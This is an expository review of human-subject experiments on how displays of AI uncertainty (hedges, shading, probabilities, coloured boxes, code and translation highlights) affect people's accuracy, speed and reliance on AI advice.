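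The researchers also estimate the gain at the error rate the company sees in normal use, and the company should base its decision on that estimate. To raise accuracy by six points in the experiment without affecting right answers, the display has to raise the share of wrong answers that people correct from 40% to 64%. If only 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong in normal use, the same improvement would raise accuracy by 2.4 points.

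## Experiments with online participants

Much of the evidence on uncertainty displays comes from paid participants on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In these experiments, first-person hedges made people more accurate without slowing them down overall. Percentages and shading on AI-written text changed how people worked but didn't make them more accurate. The clearest gain in both quality and speed came in a visual task, where coloured borders showed people which boxes to check.

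### Hedged answers

Kim and colleagues collected data on Mechanical Turk in September 2023 for their experiment with hedged medical answers. The table compares their 404 participants by group. In the two groups with hedges, half of the AI's answers opened with one, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Minutes per question |
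|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the results do not show that first-person wording is better. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

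The three groups with AI took about the same time overall, but the hedges changed how people divided that time between answers. In the impersonal group, people spent 2.23 minutes on a hedged answer and 1.84 on an unhedged one, a significant difference of 23 seconds. In the first-person group, the difference was 11 seconds and not significant, although people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedges therefore led people to check some answers more, but because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, the extra checking was no more likely to go to wrong answers than to right ones.

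People in the first-person group got 75.7% of questions right when the AI's answer was hedged and 73.6% when it was not, compared with 63.9% in the unhedged group. The 9-point gain is puzzling because most of the advantage also appeared on answers without a hedge. Seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful with every answer, or the group may have contained more careful people by chance.

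The same data allow a rough estimate of what better-placed hedges could do. Suppose hedges appeared on exactly the four wrong answers, and people reacted to each hedge as they did in the experiment. The first-person group would get 92.2% of questions right when the AI was right and unhedged, and 52.0% when it was wrong and hedged. Their average would be 72.1%, compared with 67.9% without any hedges. For the impersonal wording, accuracy would rise from 63.8% to 71.4%. The real gain could be larger, because people would probably take hedges more seriously once they noticed that every hedged answer was wrong. Many people would still accept wrong answers that came with a warning.

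The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people an LLM's answers to 40 questions and found that readers overestimated how reliable the usual responses were (UC Irvine, 2025). In a second experiment, they matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers began with "I am not sure the answer is A". This brought readers' confidence closer to the model's. The experiment measured how far people believed the answers and did not show that they would make better decisions.

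In another early test, Spatharioti and colleagues used colour instead of words to mark the uncertain parts of an AI search tool's answers. Kim and colleagues include this among the evidence that showing uncertainty is promising, particularly when the estimates are well calibrated.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little to stating it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. The three groups were almost equally confident in their own decisions, averaging 5.70 to 5.78 on a 7-point scale. People were significantly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, but they may also have found those cases easier.

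### Scores, diagrams and word shading

Villavicencio and colleagues used similar medical questions to compare shaded words, a diagram of claims and arguments, and a single score for the whole answer. They recruited 192 US residents who didn't work in medicine through Prolific. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
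|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Diagram | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Single score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or time, though the experiment was too small to rule out useful effects. The shading raised agreement, while the diagram and the single score left it about the same but significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. That may be a useful correction, because AI advice can make people more confident whether or not the advice is right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice nearly doubled people's reported confidence.

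Participants who saw the single score were the least accurate. They accepted 77% of the AI's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% in the baseline group, although the difference in pattern was not significant. Their confidence in the AI also differed less between right and wrong answers. The baseline group rated their confidence at 4.20 out of 5 when the AI was right and 2.80 when it was wrong, a gap of 1.40 points. With the single score, the gap was 0.82. People evidently had other ways to spot a weak answer, such as broken links or incoherent reasoning, and a score that didn't reflect these problems may have reassured them.

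Participants shown the diagram opened the AI's links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the baseline group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the AI tool already seemed to summarise all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of outside sources.

However, people who saw the diagram targeted their remaining checks better. They searched the web on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, a significant difference that the baseline group did not show. They still accepted 52% of the wrong answers, the same share as the baseline group. They seem to have searched without finding the information they needed, or without recognising it.

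### Coloured boxes in street scenes

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues asked 120 Prolific participants to drag the edges of a model's boxes into place around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in 15 images each. Participants could see the evidence they needed in the images. Half of them saw plain boxes. The other half saw boxes with borders coloured on a scale from blue to red, with red showing the most uncertainty in the model's estimate of the box's position.

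The main outcome was overlap with the true box:

overlap = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by either box

The model's boxes had an average overlap of 86.9%. People with plain boxes, the baseline group, raised this to 88.28%, and those with coloured boxes raised it to 88.98%. For a box 100 pixels wide that is the right size but too far to one side, these overlaps correspond to errors of 7.0, 6.2 and 5.8 pixels. The improvements are small in absolute terms, but the improvement with coloured boxes was about 50% larger than with plain ones.

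Time per image fell from 26.69 to 24.76 seconds (7.2%), which would save about 32 minutes over 1,000 images. The evidence for this saving is weak because the overall difference in time was significant only in a one-tailed test. The improvement in overlap was significant in both the one-tailed test (p = 0.015) and the two-tailed mixed model (p = 0.030).

When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the model's initial boxes, the gain in overlap fell from 0.70 to 0.40 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.136). They attribute this to easy images, where the colours help little. On the medium and difficult images alone, the adjusted gain was 0.55 points and still significant (p = 0.040). But in a randomised experiment, this kind of adjustment shrinks an effect mainly when the groups differed at the start. Each person received a random selection of images, so people with coloured boxes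 may have started with slightly better boxes.

The results by image difficulty support the idea that colours help most where the model performs poorly. On easy images, there was no significant difference in overlap or time. On medium images, overlap improved (p = 0.002), and on difficult ones people were about 2.8 seconds faster (p = 0.018). After Holm's correction for the six one-tailed tests, two for each level of difficulty, only the improvement in overlap on medium images remains significant.

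The best evidence for how the display worked is which boxes people chose to edit. The researchers recorded whether people changed the model's boxes in more than 10,000 individual box reviews. In the baseline group, people were less likely to edit a box the more uncertain the model was about it. With colours, this pattern reversed, and people edited uncertain boxes more often and left more of the certain ones alone. The researchers had also told this group to pay special attention to uncertain boxes, so the reversal shows that people can follow such a signal, but the colours alone might have had a smaller effect.

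### Probabilities and sets of possible answers

A display can also show the AI's alternative answers. Two experiments in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a list that gave the model's probability for every answer option. The participants were university students, who earned money for each correct answer. In each experiment, the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

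In the first experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles of a kind common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and people chose the missing pattern from eight options. In the second experiment, 80 people answered written logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. Each group had 20 people.

| What people saw | Correct on visual puzzles | Correct on logic questions |
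|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |

Of all the displays, the probabilities gave the best results on the puzzles and the worst on the logic questions. According to Cohen and colleagues, this is because the model spread its probabilities more on puzzles it was likely to get wrong, but on the logic questions it usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability, right or wrong. The list was therefore little help to people in deciding when to doubt a logic answer.

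The result on the puzzles is uncertain, because the 7-point advantage over the AI's answer alone has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +17 points, even if we treat every answer as independent. According to the paper's abstract, the probability display led to significantly higher accuracy than explanations, but its margin over AI-written explanations was only 3.5 points. The significant differences in accuracy were for a policy that accepted the AI's answer when its probability was well above the runner-up's and otherwise used the person's answer. This policy reached 69.5% accuracy, but the researchers calculated that figure after the experiment, and no participant followed the policy.

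There is stronger evidence that the probabilities helped people catch errors on the puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people with the probabilities rejected its answer and found the right one 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% with AI-written explanations. But on the logic questions, explanations gave the highest rate, at 47.5%. The paper has also circulated as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, with a subtitle about different strategies for different tasks, which describes these results better than a general paradox of persuasion does.

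A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that people may ignore a display of the AI's confidence because they rely on their own, which may be no better calibrated. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and the explanation did not raise it further. When people had disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had rated their own confidence at 1 out of 5, but only 36% of the time if they had rated it at 5.

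#### How prediction sets work

A prediction set lists the answers that a model's output does not rule out, without their probabilities. The usual method, conformal prediction, chooses the cut-off for including an answer so that a specified share of prediction sets contain the right one.

Suppose designers want 90% of the lists to contain the right answer, and they have 99 puzzles with known solutions. For each puzzle, they note the probability the model gave to the right answer. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th, say 0.10, as the cut-off. For a new puzzle, the display lists every option with a probability of at least 0.10. If the model gives three options 0.48, 0.30 and 0.12 and the other five 0.02 each, the display lists three. If it gives one option 0.94, the display lists only that one.

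The 90% guarantee holds on average for new puzzles that resemble the 99, but not necessarily for difficult puzzles alone or for lists of a particular length. It also does not make a poor signal informative. On the logic questions, the model was right 60% of the time but gave a very high probability to most of its answers. For the lists to include the right answer 90% of the time, the cut-off would have to be so low that most lists would contain nearly every option, which would reflect the model's uncertainty but not help people choose.

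People also need some knowledge to benefit from a list. Suppose the model's first choice is right 60% of the time and the list contains the right answer 90% of the time. People choosing from the list will do better than the model's first choice only if they pick the right answer more than two-thirds of the time when it is listed (0.60 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 67%). A radiologist choosing among three possible diagnoses may be able to do that, but someone who has never heard of any of them will probably pick the first.

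For numbers, the equivalent is a range or a distribution. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues on house prices, in which a dot plot showed how likely different values were. The plot made people slow down and think more analytically. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. "Quality" is overlap for the boxes and the share of correct answers for everything else.

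| Experiment | Display | Change in quality | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedges | +8.9 points | No significant change |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Shading, diagram or score | −0.9 to −4.0 points, not significant | No significant change |
| Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues | Coloured boxes | +0.70 points | −7.2%, uncertain |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | Probabilities | +7.0 points, uncertain | Not an outcome |
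| Cohen and colleagues, logic | Probabilities | −1.5 points | Not an outcome |

#### Quality of the signal

Comparing the puzzles with the logic questions gives the most direct evidence that the signal matters. Both experiments used the same kind of display and the same share of wrong answers, but the probabilities seemed to help only where they separated right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks also differed and each included only four wrong answers.

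Other experiments fit this explanation. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues calibrated their model's uncertainty before showing it to anyone. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, also calibrated theirs, and showing it improved people's decisions in the first of two online experiments. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not adjust their model's estimates, because current products would show them that way. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers.

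*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) had 210 people decide whether to accept an AI's placements on a board. When the AI's messages were generic, people accepted nearly every placement. Two groups made the best decisions, one that received hedged messages and one that could see the board. The group in which the model did its own hedging, as it would have to in a product, was not among the best.

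But signal quality can't explain Kim and colleagues' result, because their hedges were unrelated to the AI's errors. As the previous section explained, a general warning can raise accuracy when half of the AI's answers are wrong. None of the experiments in the table used a placebo display to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the signal.

#### Locating the error

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more precise marks help people more, even though they leave less to search. Shaded words were the most precise of the three displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, and they made people more willing to agree with the AI, including when it was wrong.

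The useful level of detail for showing uncertainty seems to be the one at which people make corrections. Precision may matter less for a yes-or-no question, because people only need to know whether the whole answer is wrong, and a shaded word in the third sentence may not affect that. In a street scene with ten boxes, people correct each box separately, so knowing which one to fix saves them from looking closely at the other nine. However, the colour did not show which edge of a box was out of place, because the researchers had averaged the uncertainty of all four edges into one value.

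#### Correcting what the display marks

Anyone can see that a box cuts off the back of a car, and fixing it by dragging the edge takes a second or two. Checking the AI's answer about a rare disease takes a search, some reading and enough background to understand the result. This may explain why people with the diagram still accepted wrong answers, even though they searched more often when the AI was wrong. Another participant in the same experiment reported carefully checking answers with web searches and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions right.

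The success of explanations on the logic questions supports this account. People can immediately check a written argument about a short text, line by line. But an explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which people have to translate back into a picture before they can test the explanation. On the puzzles, explanations mostly persuaded people to agree.

Yet people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could often have corrected the AI. On the questions it got wrong, people who worked without it were right about twice as often as people who saw its unhedged answers. People who saw those answers rarely searched the internet because they lacked a reason to look.

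#### How much people checked already

Regardless of the displays, the two medical experiments differed in how much their baseline groups relied on the AI. In the baseline group of Kim and colleagues, people agreed with the AI 81% of the time and opened its links on about a third of the questions, compared with 67% and more than half in the baseline group of Villavicencio and colleagues. Many people in the second group wrote that they already knew AI answers could be wrong, so they had less to learn from a warning.

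The comparison is rough, because the experiments also differed in their questions, AI model and page layout. The later one had a built-in search panel, which makes it easier for participants to check answers. But if the public has become more sceptical since 2023, researchers can't assume that a hedge would raise accuracy as much today.

A display can also lead people to check less. In the online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. Putting less effort into confident predictions is efficient if they are nearly always right, but it lets errors through if the model is overconfident.

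I can't attribute the results to a single cause because the experiments differ in too many ways.

### What short tasks with paid strangers cannot show

The experiments on medical questions and on street scenes each took about 20 to 25 minutes, which is long enough to learn how a display works but not how far to trust it. Someone who uses an AI assistant every day discovers some of its mistakes and can learn whether its warnings were justified, which participants can't do when they answer eight questions without feedback. Over weeks, people might get better at using a good signal, or they might stop noticing it. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues say that longer studies are needed to see whether people come to rely too much on the colours and stop inspecting the boxes marked as certain.

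Participants also can't stop using the tool if they dislike it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a 5-point scale. One participant found it too noncommittal to trust. Outside an experiment, such a person might switch to an AI that sounds confident and lose the protection of the hedges.

Online participants also have little at stake. Someone who answers a question about a stranger's disease wrongly loses at most part of a small bonus. People with symptoms of their own might check every claim, or be too worried to read a percentage calmly. The low stakes also make the response times hard to generalize, since participants paid a fixed amount want to finish. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure time less reliably online than in a laboratory.

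The samples are also unusually attentive. Kim and colleagues initially recruited workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification and then excluded 38% of the responses. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues kept only people who reached an overlap of at least 90% on a practice image. These rules remove careless answers, but they also exclude the hurried and distracted people who will use real products. Those people may need a warning most or be the least likely to notice it.

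The AI was wrong on 40% to 50% of the questions in the medical, puzzle and logic experiments, and some of its answers came from outdated systems. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a layperson may find the remaining ones harder to recognise. People who know the subject have a better chance of acting on a highlighted word, so results from online participants can't show whether highlights help a programmer or a translator.

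## Experiments with programmers, translators and other professionals

Professionals can often tell what is wrong with a highlighted word and fix it themselves, so they should benefit more from an uncertainty display than online participants do. The evidence is mixed. Programmers finished sooner when the highlights marked code that other programmers had changed than when they marked code to which the model had assigned a low probability. Professional translators corrected more planted errors with highlights, but they were not consistently faster, and most said the highlights hadn't helped.

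### Highlighted code

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran their main experiment with 30 employees of a large US technology company. All had experience with Python, half of them for more than five years, but 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool. Each programmer corrected three short programs, one without highlights, one with probability highlights and one with edit highlights. The researchers randomised the order of the programs and the type of highlighting in each. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the unit tests as often as they liked.

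The faulty programs came from Codex in June 2022, so this is an early result. Probability highlights marked every token that Codex had given a probability below 0.694. Edit highlights came from the edit model, which reflects what earlier programmers had changed in the same code.

Besides the base 7 converter, one program was supposed to check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Its logic was mostly sound, but it used the wrong function name and syntax that doesn't exist in Python. Another program, which was supposed to find the most common word in a paragraph, had two small errors. The edit highlights marked exactly those two errors, while the probability highlights marked one of them, along with a comment and some correct code.

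| | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights (p = 0.003). A company deciding whether to add highlights needs the comparison with unhighlighted code, where the evidence is weaker. Edit highlights saved an average of 40 seconds (p = 0.066), although the mean time was lower on all three programs. Programmers also added significantly less code with edit highlights than without highlights, which suggests that they did less rewriting.

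#### The ten-minute limit

The researchers recorded ten minutes for everyone who ran out of time, so the mean times partly reflect how many people finished. We can calculate from the means that the programmers who finished took about 7.6 minutes without highlights and 7.5 with edit highlights. Almost all of the difference between the means therefore comes from the completion rates, which were 30% without highlights and 56% with edit highlights. If we treat the attempts as independent, the difference in completion rates has a p-value of about 0.04.

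Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the advantage of edit highlights over probability highlights would have been larger without the time limit. That is plausible, but nobody knows how long the unfinished programs would have taken. If most of the programmers without highlights were about to finish, a longer limit would have narrowed the gap in completion rates.

The time limit also explains why experienced programmers passed so few tests. On the base 7 and common-word programs, everyone who submitted in time passed every test, with or without highlights. The share of tests passed therefore mostly reflects who finished and adds little independent evidence that edit highlights help. The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.145). With 30 attempts per condition, most of which passed either all the tests or none, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about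 35 percentage points or more.

Programmers who finished the prime-factor program without highlights passed all the tests, while those who finished it with edit highlights passed half of them on average. At most 11 people attempted it in each condition and fewer finished, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the highlights may also have led people to submit the program once they had dealt with the marked places.

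Something similar may have happened with the base 7 program, where deleting the extra "0" left one untested case wrong. Three of the nine programmers with edit highlights missed that case, compared with two of the 11 without highlights. Those who missed it took an average of 6.84 minutes to submit with edit highlights and 7.53 without. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention overreliance as a possible explanation but consider the evidence inconclusive.

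#### Which marks changed what programmers did

Programmers changed 65% of the tokens that the edit highlights marked. In the condition without highlights, programmers changed 47% of the same tokens, so the highlights added about 18 percentage points.

For probability highlights, the corresponding figures were 26% and 23%, so the marks made almost no difference. These programmers did not follow the marks automatically. One recalled a highlight on every second or third line, called it noise and "completely ignored it". In the online medical experiment, by contrast, word shading made people more willing to accept the AI's answers. Programmers can read and run the marked code, while many online participants had no equally quick way to test a medical claim.

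The edit highlights were close to an oracle display but imperfect. At least two-thirds of the earlier programmers had changed each marked token, but fewer than half of the later programmers changed those tokens when they worked without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of earlier programmers and perhaps to the time limit.

For new code, a company would have to predict edits from logs of how programmers changed other programs, so the 40-second saving is best read as an uncertain estimate of how much time a very good signal can save in a short exercise.

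#### What programmers thought

Programmers rated the edit highlights significantly more useful than the probability highlights, but the mean rating for the edit highlights was only neutral, at 3.92 out of 7. Several said the highlights showed where to look but not what to do. One did not know whether to delete the highlighted code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

Thirteen programmers ranked the tool with edit highlights first overall, nine chose the tool without highlights and eight chose the tool with probability highlights. These rankings are weak evidence about the highlights, because each tool had come with a different program and people mainly judged the quality of its code. One programmer ranked the edit highlights last "by a long shot" and put the probability highlights first because that tool had supplied Python code that worked.

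In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed the programmers other designs. The programmers strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, and most disliked a single score for the whole program because they would still have to find the error themselves. They also asked for explanations of why the model was unsure and for control over how much it highlighted.

### Code assistants with newer models

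*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested a related design with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a newer code-writing model. Its assistant adds much more than highlights, so the study isn't a replication. Pilot tests showed two faults in highlighting by raw probabilities. The model often spread probability across harmless alternatives, such as different variable names, which covered the code in marks. It also often assigned high probability to popular functions that were unsafe.

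They therefore used a second language model to compare each token with the alternatives the first model had considered. HiLDe highlights a token strongly only if an alternative would considerably change what the program does. Programmers can open a list of the alternatives, each with a short explanation, and choose one. The assistant then rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

Sixteen students and two professional software engineers tried HiLDe. Each completed two tasks with it and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternative programs. The researchers chose tasks, such as storing passwords, for which a model is likely to write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security.

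With HiLDe, participants' code contained an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities, compared with 3.89 with the ordinary assistant (p = 0.01). They also took longer, averaging about 515 seconds per task compared with 396 (p = 0.053). The paper doesn't give a unit for these times, but only seconds fit the 15-minute limit. If the vulnerability counts cover both tasks, participants spent a little over three extra minutes for each vulnerability they avoided. That is time well spent on a password database, but perhaps not on a script that will be run only once.

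The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the highlights. Every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely, because the assistant suggested only one method and participants did not discover the stronger ones. HiLDe listed stronger methods and explained them. A highlight alone would have shown participants that the choice was doubtful, but most knew little about security and might not have known what to use instead. That would fit the earlier programmers' complaint that marks did not show them what to change.

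Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with HiLDe (4.4 out of 5) and with the ordinary assistant (4.5). Anaya González and colleagues conclude that HiLDe gave people a more accurate sense of how good their code was, since the code was better and confidence was about the same. This is weak evidence of better calibration, because a 5-point rating has no fixed meaning as a probability. The ratings also don't show whether people could tell their secure solutions from their insecure ones. The paper's text reports higher trust in AI-written code with HiLDe, but its figures show lower trust (3.39 compared with 3.72).

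Programmers could benefit from a display that helps them judge AI-written code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true at a given point. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, so their confidence gave them little warning of when they were wrong. The study also tested written explanations of the code, but not uncertainty displays, which are a different kind of transparency tool.

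A better signal may be hard to find. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) measured uncertainty in three code-writing models and found it only weakly related to whether their code was correct. When the models used their uncertainty to decide what to revise, they usually solved fewer problems. No programmers took part, but the result suggests that the problem with probability highlights was not limited to Codex. The paper proposes using uncertainty to decide when to run more demanding checks, such as running the code. A failed test also gives a programmer much stronger evidence of a fault than a highlighted word does.

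### Highlighted translations

Translators who correct machine translations face a similar task, and researchers have built systems that predict which words are wrong. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how accurate these predictions must be to help translators.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that the system marks):

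F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a translation has 20 wrong words and a system marks 20 words, including 16 of the wrong ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. The best systems at the time scored between 60% and 63%. With the same number of marks, such a system would catch 12 or 13 of the 20 wrong words and mark seven or eight correct words by mistake.

Shenoy and colleagues had 17 participants correct 32 segments of text machine-translated from English into German. The participants saw predictions either from a real system with an F1 of 63.5% or from simulated systems with F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95%. To simulate a system, the researchers started with the correct labels and reversed some of them, more often for nouns, where the real system made most of its mistakes. They concluded that predictions need an F1 of at least 80% to help, well above what existing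 systems achieved.

Their main experiment combined four levels of accuracy with two colour schemes, and all eight combinations used marked text. It could therefore show that accurate marks work better than inaccurate ones, but not whether marked text works better than plain text, because it had no condition without marks.

At the more useful levels of accuracy, participants preferred a gradient from red to green over plain red and green. But for the simulated systems, the researchers had picked each word's confidence at random from the range for its label, so the exact shade gave no information beyond whether the system had labelled the word right or wrong. Participants may have found the gradient more pleasant or more believable, but they can't have preferred it because the shades were informative.

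### The QE4PE study

Sarti and colleagues tested a state-of-the-art error predictor against both plain text and an oracle display, which allowed them to see whether better predictions would solve the problem. Their study involved 42 professional translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch, and had five stages:

1. Three translators per language corrected the machine translations, and the researchers derived the oracle highlights from their changes.
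2. Twelve other translators per language practised on a few documents, all with the same highlights, so that the researchers could measure their speed.
3. Over the next two weeks, these 24 translators corrected the main set of 51 documents, containing about 6,800 English words. Each worked in one of four conditions.
4. The same 24 translators corrected a few more documents without highlights.
5. Six further translators per language marked the remaining errors in a sample of the results.

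About half of the text came from biomedical abstracts and the rest from social media posts. In the main stage, three translators per language worked with plain text, three with oracle highlights, and three with "trained highlights", which came from XCOMET, a model trained on people's error annotations.

The last three had uncertainty highlights, which came from the translation model itself. The researchers ran the model ten times, switching off different random parts of its network each time, and measured how much each word's probability varied. More variation indicated more uncertainty about the word.

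#### Speed

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Translators who were fast or slow in the practice stage stayed that way in every condition. In Dutch, the fastest translators exceeded 300 characters per minute only with plain text or oracle highlights, which may mean that inaccurate highlights slowed them down.

The results for Italian are hard to interpret. The paper's text says that highlights significantly increased the Italian translators' speed. However, the statistical model behind this claim predicts editing time, and its coefficients for Italian translators with highlights are positive, which suggests they took longer. With three translators in each condition, neither interpretation is secure.

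Sarti and colleagues also compared how fast translators worked with highlights in the main stage and without them afterwards. Two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, but the same proportion were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three.

The researchers suggest that highlights in biomedical texts often marked errors of meaning, which required translators to look up terms, while those in social media posts marked awkward style, which is quick to fix. This explanation is sensible and fits the earlier calculation that a display's value depends on how long a check takes. But the last stage contained only two biomedical documents and six sets of social media posts, so differences between the documents could explain some of the contrast.

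#### Planted errors

The clearest sign that highlights helped comes from the 13 errors that the researchers planted. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of these errors, while those with highlights corrected between 60% and 63%. The paper reports this as "16-20% more", meaning percentage points. The relative increase is about 40%.

The last column in the table leaves out one document, for reasons explained below.

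| Highlights | Planted errors marked | Errors corrected | Corrected without that document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44% | 57% |
| Oracle | 65% | 63% | 67% |
| Trained | 62% | 60% | 70% |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 65% |

The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 errors in both languages, while the other two displays marked fewer than two-thirds of them. Translators corrected just as many errors with the other two displays, which suggests that the marks did not help them find the errors. For example, the oracle highlights missed a wrong acronym in both languages, but 58% of the translators using them corrected it, a higher share than among the translators whose display had marked it.

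Translators also left highlighted errors uncorrected. One planted error removed the negation from a sentence about finding no significant differences. The uncertainty highlights marked the error in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw them restored the negation, compared with three of the six who had plain text.

Much of the gain comes from one document with three wrong acronyms. None of the six translators with plain text corrected any of them, while those with highlights corrected 28% to 50%. Without that document, the gain falls from 16–19 points to 8–13.

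The rest of the gain may have come from highlights making translators check the whole text more carefully, including the unmarked parts, or the translators with plain text may have happened to be less thorough people. The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations. Each condition gave 78 chances to correct an error, and even if we treat these as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the smallest gain runs from about 1 to 32 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because only six people provided the chances and they were therefore not independent.

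#### Other errors

The results for errors are less favourable. The table shows the average number of errors that reviewers found in the sampled text edited by the three translators in each condition.

| Highlights | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine translation | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| None | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Oracle | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
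| Trained | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
| Uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |

In Italian, translators with oracle highlights left by far the fewest errors, and those with uncertainty highlights left more than twice as many major errors as those with plain text. In Dutch, uncertainty highlights gave the best results, and oracle highlights gave worse results than plain text.

It would be hard to explain why oracle highlights should be the best method in Italian and among the worst in Dutch. A simpler explanation is that translators were assigned by chance to groups of only three, so some groups may have had more careful translators, who leave fewer errors with any display. The good Italian result may be real, but the Dutch result is an equally good reason to doubt it.

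#### Finding errors or prompting edits

Translators may edit a highlighted word either because it has a real problem or because the highlight led them to change something they would otherwise have accepted. To separate these possibilities, Sarti and colleagues compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had worked with plain text, so the highlights couldn't have influenced them. If these translators also edited the words that a display would have marked, the display must be marking words that professionals want to change.

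The table gives the share of characters that translators edited in marked and unmarked text. "Unaided" refers to the translators with plain text.

| Highlights | Marked text, with highlights | Marked text, unaided | Unmarked text, with highlights | Unmarked text, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, oracle | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, trained | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
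| Dutch, oracle | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, trained | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |

All the displays located real problems. Italian translators who worked without highlights edited the text that the oracle highlights would have marked six times as often as the rest. The weakest display, the Dutch uncertainty highlights, had a ratio of 1.8. For highlights on random words, the ratio was only about 1.2 in Italian and 1.1 in Dutch. The trained highlights came from a model that had learned from human annotations, but they were not significantly more precise or complete than the uncertainty highlights. A company that runs its own translation model could therefore get highlights of similar quality from that model, without training an error predictor.

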